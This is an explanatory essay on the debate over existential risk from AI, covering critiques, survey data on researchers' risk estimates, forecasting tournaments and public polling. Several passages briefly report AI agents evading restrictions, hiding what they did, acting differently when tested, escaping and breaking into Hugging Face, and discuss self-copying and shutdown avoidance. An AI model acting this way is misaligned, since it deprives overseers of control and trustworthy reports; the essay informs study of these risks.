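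The remaining disagreement is mostly about recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improving AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They see a widening gap between open-ended work and tasks with answers that software can check, where AI improves rapidly. They had leading AI agents do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that AI could not yet replace AI researchers, but these were first results, and the team plans to repeat the test regularly because models are changing quickly. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*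 takes the middle position that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a sudden takeoff.

Even sceptics of a takeoff now give it a substantial probability. In a November discussion hosted by Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they were describing the median outcome. Even if they are right, the risk could still be serious, because someone who is 80% confident of a normal future has to plan for the other 20%.

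### Is the argument just speculation?

Journalists have often crudely dismissed existential risk from AI because of where the idea came from. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, quotes a 2023 Washington Post piece that called it "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) trace today's debates to the science fiction of the 1990s and consider it a scandal that the idea still has influence. This history is incomplete, since Wiener and Good published the main arguments in the 1960s, and an idea that came from a novel could still be true.

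In a 2024 paper, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not supplied the strong evidence it needs. Among his reasons are that improvements become harder to find, and that a shortage of one input, such as computing power or experimental data, can hold up a whole process however fast the rest of it runs. AI's growing role in AI research, which supporters can now cite, does not by itself answer either objection.

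Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and the 2% expressed the astronomers' ignorance, which further measurements removed. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that anyone can put a useful number on the risk from misalignment. Car insurers can work from past accidents and poker players from exact odds, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither and must rely on personal judgement. At the Munk Debate, for example, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, whereas LeCun compared it with the risk from an asteroid, which Tegmark took to mean one in 100 million, a figure at least ten million times smaller than his own.

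They conclude from this that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's asteroid example also supports the other side. Astronomers responded to a 2% chance of impact by measuring more carefully, and would have been foolish to ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments should fund research on AI risks, so the dispute is over what else to do before the results are in. They cite nuclear war as a risk that is not speculative, yet an analyst's 10% estimate of it is also a personal judgement, and governments still work hard to prevent it. So the lack of a well-founded probability doesn't rule out action. They could answer that many people doubt AI could take over, while nobody doubts that nuclear war is possible.

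Parts of the argument have also become testable. Researchers can check whether agents evade restrictions, hide what they did or behave differently when they recognise a test, and by 2026 they had seen examples of such behaviour. Nobody can test the last step, in which people permanently lose control. Bostrom's treacherous turn makes the argument harder to test, because it predicts that a dangerous AI would behave well at first. People who rely on it need to say what evidence would change their minds. Such evidence could come from a reliable method of reading a model's goals from its internals, if it kept finding harmless goals as models improved. Critics can make testable claims too. Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In 2023 the charge of speculation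 applied to nearly the whole argument for existential risk, but by late 2026 it applied mainly to claims about the speed of self-improvement and the permanence of a loss of control.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender fear that dramatic stories about the future use up limited attention, money and legislators' time, to the benefit of companies whose products are doing harm now. In 2023 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged readers of Scientific American to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype", and the journal Nature made a similar argument in an editorial. The worry is older than ChatGPT. A scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that AGI is easy to talk about because it comes with vivid stories, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

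In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether these stories crowd out other concerns. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of the existential risk headlines compared with no headlines.

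| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 1 February 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 13 June 2024 |
| **Participants** | 3,000 (US) | 3,000 (half US, half UK) | 4,800 (US) |
| **AI can cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5)** | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| **AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5)** | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| **Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10)** | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
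| **Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10)** | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Reading about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause it, but did not consistently make them worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In Study 2, as the critics feared, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter, but the effect narrowly missed significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested (adjusted *P* = 0.051). It did not reappear in the larger third study, so it was probably chance. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. According to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes announced the findings by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", so sympathy with the doomsayers can't explain the result.

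The experiments can't show how months of hearing about extinction affects people, because participants saw only five headlines. More importantly, they can't show how lawmakers, editors or funders behave. A survey respondent can give every danger a high rating, but a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software. Gebru and Bender were largely complaining about institutions, on which Hoes and Gilardi have no data. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

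If talk of extinction was meant to distract people from other concerns about AI, for a long time it did not work very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public campaigns, concluded that messages about existential risk had failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. The following year, a warning about extinction reached an enormous audience of people who were already angry about electricity bills and data centres. This fits better with the idea that worries about AI reinforce each other than with the idea that they compete.

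Narayanan and Kapoor make a related objection that the experiments do not address. People who fear superintelligence will want few companies to hold powerful AI, under close government control, while people who fear monopoly, surveillance or inequality will want power spread widely, including through models that anyone can download. Some measures, such as protection for whistleblowers, serve both goals. But where the goals conflict, a policy meant to prevent extinction could make present harms worse even if nobody stops worrying about them.

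### Are the warnings marketing?

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning team, argued in 2023 that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open-source models. That June the investor Marc Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers stood to profit. He cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. An essay in Flux suggests that companies warn about a hypothetical threat because doing so costs them far less than dealing with the harm their products already do.

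These accusations lead to different predictions. A company seeking regulatory capture should lobby for strict rules that it can afford and its competitors cannot. Sam Altman's request for licences in 2023 fitted that prediction well, and support for mandatory outside audits would fit it too. But in September 2026, Axios reported, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Those efforts count against Ng's theory, at least for OpenAI, and support Bores's complaint that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI could reply that it is preparing safeguards that no law yet requires, such as a policy of reporting serious incidents, but a company can drop voluntary safeguards when they become inconvenient.

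OpenAI's handling of its own safeguards has drawn similar criticism. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge and Miotti (2026) cite a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models were dangerous. About a week earlier, OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest rating on its scale, in one of its models. Bilge and Miotti work for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

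Warnings from people who resigned are harder to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before he could keep any of his shares. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand and he kept them. Willingness to give up money shows that a person is sincere, but it gives outsiders little evidence about the executives who stayed.

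Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that slowing AI down would probably be good if people could do it smoothly and everywhere at once. Dario Amodei went further in September 2026 and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps he proposed, the first of which was for companies to let in outside evaluators. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, treats the appeal as "civilized self-deception" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). On that reading, Amodei isn't lying, but he isn't a reliable guide to what Anthropic will do either.

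On balance, the evidence is consistent with AI company leaders being sincerely afraid while their companies resist binding limits. Their motives affect how far to trust their claims, especially those outsiders can't check, but have no bearing on the arguments of Hinton and Bengio, who have no AI model to sell. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, accept that the calls for a slowdown may be self-serving but still think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

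### The case for speed

Accelerationists doubt the warnings and also think faster progress in AI is a moral good. "Effective accelerationism", a movement that began on social media in 2022, took its name partly to mock effective altruism. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published by Andreessen in October 2023, is the best-known statement of the case. In it he called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", a phrase Farrell and Shalizi quote as typical of the genre. He argued that growth comes from technology, that more technology can solve nearly every material problem, and that AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. He therefore held anyone who slows AI down responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, and likened this to murder. He also listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI,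 so the suspicion of self-interest applies to him at least as much as to the people he accuses.

By 2023, whether to speed up or slow down had become one of the main arguments about AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, identified this as one of three central debates after interviewing 57 AI professionals and analysing millions of newspaper articles and social media posts.

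The accelerationists are right that delay could do harm. Roughly 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about eight billion. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives, or 0.75% of everyone alive. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is lower if AI would prevent only some deaths, or if future generations count.

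Someone who shares LeCun's estimate of the risk should therefore want no delay, while someone who shares Paul Christiano's should accept a long one if it makes AI safer. LeCun also doubts that a delay would help. According to von Wendt, he expects engineers to reach safe superhuman AI by building and improving it step by step, in which case they would learn little by waiting.

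## What do AI researchers believe, and why do they disagree?

Of the AI researchers who answered a large survey in October 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. But 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, which means many held both views. How worried researchers seem depends heavily on which researchers are surveyed and what questions they are asked.

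### The AI Impacts surveys

Those figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences nearly the same questions. In 2016, 352 people replied (about 21% of those contacted), and in the summer of 2022, 738 replied (17%). For the 2023 survey the group widened its list from two conferences to six publication venues, offered each respondent $50, and received 2,778 replies (15%). It ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

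*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 survey results together. For one question, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the median for the best outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023.

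In 2022 and 2023 the group also asked more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one randomly chosen version of that question.

| What the question asked about | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Extremely bad" long-run outcome** | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 38% |
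| **AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment** | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| **The same, within 100 years** | – | – | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| **Inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment** | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

In the last row, people asked about extinction from loss of control of AI gave twice the median probability of those asked about extinction from AI by any route. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. Nobody saw both versions of the question, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers rather than any individual's. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the cause, a single phrase in the question can change the headline figure from 5% to 10%.

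The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a few respondents gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers put the risk at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The mean is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 80) / 10 = 16.3%.

If the most pessimistic of the ten lowered their answer from 80% to 20%, the mean would drop to 10.3% and the median would not change. The median better describes a typical researcher, but someone who had to act on the group's advice and trusted all ten equally would have reason to use the mean, because the high answers might be correct. A newspaper can honestly report either number, but the two will give readers quite different impressions.

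None of these answers should be treated as a measurement of the risk. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human *task* by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every human *occupation* until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates ought to be close together. Respondents also expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but OpenAI's model solved a Millennium Prize problem less than three years after the survey.

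Specialists in forecasting AI have made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one quarter's set of problems. Experts who underestimate AI's future abilities may also be underestimating its danger, though not necessarily, since better systems could also turn out to be easier to control than those experts expect.

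### Why did another survey find only 3%?

In March 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London (UCL), reported results that seemed to contradict all this. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, inviting them to take part without pay. It analysed 4,260 replies from 92 countries. The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers read the 3,718 answers and sorted them by subject. Only 3%, or about 110 people, named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control, a separate category, accounted for 4%. When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% thought that the benefits were greater or that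 the two balanced.

The two surveys are compatible because they asked different questions. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and is nearly certain to flood the internet with false news would count as worried when asked for a probability of extinction, but may well answer "misinformation" when asked for a single greatest worry. Answers to an open question reflect what is already on people's minds, while answers to a closed question also include opinions people form only because the question raised the possibility.

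AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2023 and got a ranking much like UCL's. It listed eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. Respondents, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, worried most about false information such as deepfakes, which about 86% said deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh by the share who chose "extreme".

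The survey answers don't support O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than as potential superintelligence. A researcher whose greatest worry is something else may still expect AI to become superintelligent. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own summary for general readers, is more careful and treats the answers as valuable for what they reveal about current perceptions of risk, not as predictions. Read that way, the survey shows that in mid-2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, extinction was not the main worry of most people working on AI.

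### Do worried people answer more often?

Only a small share of the people contacted for each survey responded. If people who fear AI are more likely to respond, the results will exaggerate the fear. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers thought the 2023 AI Impacts results were biased towards alarm, and it drew attention to the group's funding. Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority, helped pay for the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to the framing, arguing that an organisation focused on existential risk asked researchers for a probability of extinction as though they had privileged knowledge of the future, which reveals little about how uncertain or divided they are.

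Grace answered the critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the survey's topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have joined or declined because it asked about extinction. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few sceptics could have quit when the subject came up. AI Impacts also compared respondents with people who had not replied. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average to take part, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to take part, but those who took part gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the survey's result.

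Grace's best evidence that activists did not produce the result comes from the respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to promote a cause. However, these respondents also gave many of the answers behind the overall 5%, which is a reason to take the number less seriously as expert judgement. Those who had thought about the question a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, but people who already find a risk alarming are more likely to think about it.

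A harder problem is that people are bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage. Grace replies that anyone who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1% rather than 5%, and that as far as she knows nobody has replicated the effect. AI researchers are also more used to numbers than the average graduate. These are fair reasons to believe that most researchers consider the risk more than negligible, but they don't show that the difference between 2% and 5% is meaningful.

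Other surveys, with different wordings, give results between the two extremes. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers from two of the same conferences the question about five outcomes, and the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 specialists in language technology, and 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

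The rival teams also dispute each other's response rates. UCL gives its own as 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%, against 15% for AI Impacts. Both UCL figures are right. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 of those replies (4.3%). AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who answered anything, so it should be compared with UCL's 7.6%. AI Impacts still had the higher rate, but 85% of the researchers it invited did not respond.

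### Self-improving AI and the case for slowing down

In 2023, AI researchers were almost evenly split over whether AI progress should be faster or slower. AI Impacts asked them what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change affected all projects equally. Some 35% wanted slower progress, 38% wanted faster, and 27% preferred the current speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A shift in that direction would be unsurprising after the escapes and breakthroughs of 2026. The size of any shift is uncertain because the 2023 survey covered AI progress as a whole and did not offer "stop" as an answer, and because results can depend on which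 researchers are surveyed.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected it to happen gradually, with programming assistants developing into systems that handle parts of a project and finally run whole research cycles. One professor predicted that people would then become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

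After that point the predictions diverged. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies. Company staff may find it more plausible because they see unreleased models and know how much of their own work those models already do, or because they work among people who believe in rapid progress and own shares whose value depends on it. The interviews can't be used to separate these explanations. Nearly everyone favoured making companies more transparent, but they disagreed about "red lines", meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of speeding up AI research, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use.

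Twenty of the 25 participants shared this fear, but that is not evidence that 80% of AI researchers do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had written about self-improving AI or attended workshops on it. They found ten of their 25 participants through personal connections, including a training programme for alignment researchers, or through recommendations from earlier participants. The interviews are more useful for showing how people who have thought about automated research reason about it.

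### Why argument has not brought the two sides together

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, tested whether debate would narrow the disagreement. Its tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams in which they could read and dispute one another's reasons. They ended up with these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report them:

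| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters** | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| **Nuclear and biological risk experts** | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| **AI experts** | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| **General existential risk experts** | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

After the two groups had exchanged arguments for months, the AI experts' median risk estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Superforecasters can argue that people who fear a technology may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The experts can point out that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two and mostly reward the assumption that little will change.

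The institute then tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they disagree. In 2023 it recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. They spent weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. At the end, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

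The participants still disagreed even though they could by then describe the opposing view. They differed little about the next few years. The best short-term question they found for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent testers would discover, before 2030, that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The incidents of 2026 partly met that condition, though people did regain control. Much of the sceptics' apparent optimism was an expectation that change would come slowly. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a collapse in population or widespread misery, they gave a median probability of 30%, surprisingly close to the concerned group's 40%.

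Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar diagnosis without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to analyse arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's long-running interview podcast, which has featured many AI researchers and executives. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled them as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values, then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for where the reasoning clashed. Opposing sides differed over what will happen and what causes what, but rarely over present facts. Definitions and values mattered much more in arguments about AI companions.

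Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from a failure. LeCun argues that dangerous uses of AI will meet countermeasures, as new technologies always have. He expects that a personal AI assistant could block an AI system's attempts at manipulation much as a filter blocks spam, and that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. His confidence in countermeasures depends on people surviving the first serious failure. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single error for a century or more while modifying itself, and that people would have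 no second chance if it failed.

Podcast guests are not a random sample of researchers, and three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the software had to infer. Values are among the things speakers most often leave unsaid, so the method could miss some. But Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute mainly to causes and forecasts rather than morals, and the agreement between two different methods makes the finding more credible.

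Evidence should make a dispute over causes and forecasts easier to settle than one over values, but the decisive evidence concerns AI systems more capable than people, which do not exist yet. Even good measurements of present systems leave room for argument. METR (2025) found significant disagreement over what tests of AI's research skills imply, because some people expect automated research to transform the economy and others doubt that its effects would be dramatic.

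Some researchers have never heard the argument. In another survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which underlies the claim that AI systems would seek power. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity can't explain the whole dispute, though. LeCun knows the argument well and rejects it, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks studying it.

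### What does a p(doom) figure mean?

The figures that reach the public mostly come from individuals, and they often answer different questions.

| Person | Estimate | Of what | By when | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Geoffrey Hinton** | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within 30 years | December 2024 |
| **Elon Musk** | 10–20% | AI ending humanity | No deadline | March 2024 |
| **Dario Amodei** | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | No deadline | September 2025 |
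| **Evan Hubinger** | More than 10% | AI killing all humans | Within a decade | September 2026 |
| **Yann LeCun** | Comparable to the risk from an asteroid | An existential threat from AI | No deadline | June 2023 |

Amodei's 25% is the highest number in the table but covers the vaguest outcome, which could include disasters that humanity survives. Hubinger and Hinton sound alike until one allows for their deadlines. If the risk is the same in every decade, a 10% chance of extinction per decade adds up over 30 years to

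1 − 0.9³ = 27%.

Hubinger's minimum is therefore above the top of Hinton's range. Even this conversion depends on an assumption neither man stated, because someone who thinks the danger will be concentrated in the next few years could hold both views.

A researcher's stated estimate can also reflect deference to other people. Hinton said in 2024 that he put the risk above 50%, but gave a lower figure in public because others whose judgement he respected thought it was smaller. That is sensible if they have information he lacks. But if they are adjusting their figures in response to his, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

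Such figures show roughly how seriously a person takes the danger, and others can then ask whether that person's conduct is consistent with it. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Engineers would not accept that chance of a bridge collapsing. But the difference between 10% and 15% means little, because nobody has a method precise enough to tell them apart.

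Events will hardly test these estimates either. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If humanity is still here in 2036, both will have seen the outcome they considered far more likely, and survival would favour the second person's estimate by a factor of only about 1.1. A better check is to ask both what they expect to see before then, such as how soon AI will run a research project unaided or whether a model that behaves well in tests will continue to do so after its release.

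## What does the public believe?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want their government to keep it under human control. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, just over two weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter said the pace was right, and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

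More people want to slow AI down than to stop it. That was the main finding of a September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a similar split the same month. Offered four options, 30% of Americans chose to stop developing powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety, and 47% chose to slow down. In a poll for Politico that asked 2,064 people to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted to continue, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Many people who would settle for a slowdown probably choose a pause when the main alternative is continuing, so neither 30% nor 48% is the true level of support for stopping.

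Americans already held these views before the warnings of September. In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and another 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Quinnipiac allows a better comparison because it asked the same question in March and late September. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported. In late September the figure was 53%, so six months of escaped agents, mathematical breakthroughs and talk of extinction had made no measurable difference to this expectation.

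About half of the people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But in a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently think the executives are sincere and still don't trust them.

### Has fear of extinction grown?

Comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare (Our World in Data, *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*). The table uses three questions that pollsters have repeated, the first from Pew Research Center (2026) and the second from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The third is how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and the table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

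| | Before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More concerned than excited about AI in daily life** | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| **AI does more harm than good** | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| **Concerned that AI will end the human race** | – | 46% (April), 43% (Nov) | 36% (Nov–Dec) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (Sept) |

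General concern about AI jumped in 2023 and then levelled off. Two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Pew found almost the same level of concern as a year earlier. Eight months later it was 14 points higher, and it has hardly changed since.

In April 2023, days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans about the risk of human extinction from AI, and 46% were concerned. The share was slightly lower in YouGov's (2023) November survey and had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to a survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Pew's measure of general concern about AI barely changed over the same period, so people can stay uneasy about AI while worrying less about extinction. YouGov (2025) then found that concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. Both 2025 figures have a margin of error of about four points,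 so the margin on their difference is nearly six, and the rise may be partly chance.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, a change too large to be chance. The share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Unless moderates became much less worried, fear of extinction is now more common than in 2023, and the increase is mostly on the left.

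This is a recent reversal. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, and the two were level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew text in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Around the end of May 2026, YouGov (2026) found only a five-point gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly. In a September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). President Trump had dismissed the warnings by then, which may have influenced his supporters, though 60% of his 2024 voters still told Politico's pollster that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on a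 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, called the relative lack of polarisation on AI "particularly striking". Polarisation on AI is still low by the standards of American politics, but it has grown.

### Britain before and after ChatGPT

YouGov began asking Britons in 2016, well before ChatGPT, to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction (YouGov, 2023). Robots or AI were picked by 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, after the one-sentence statement on extinction. AI was the only cause that more people picked in 2023 than 15 months earlier. Yet the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten.

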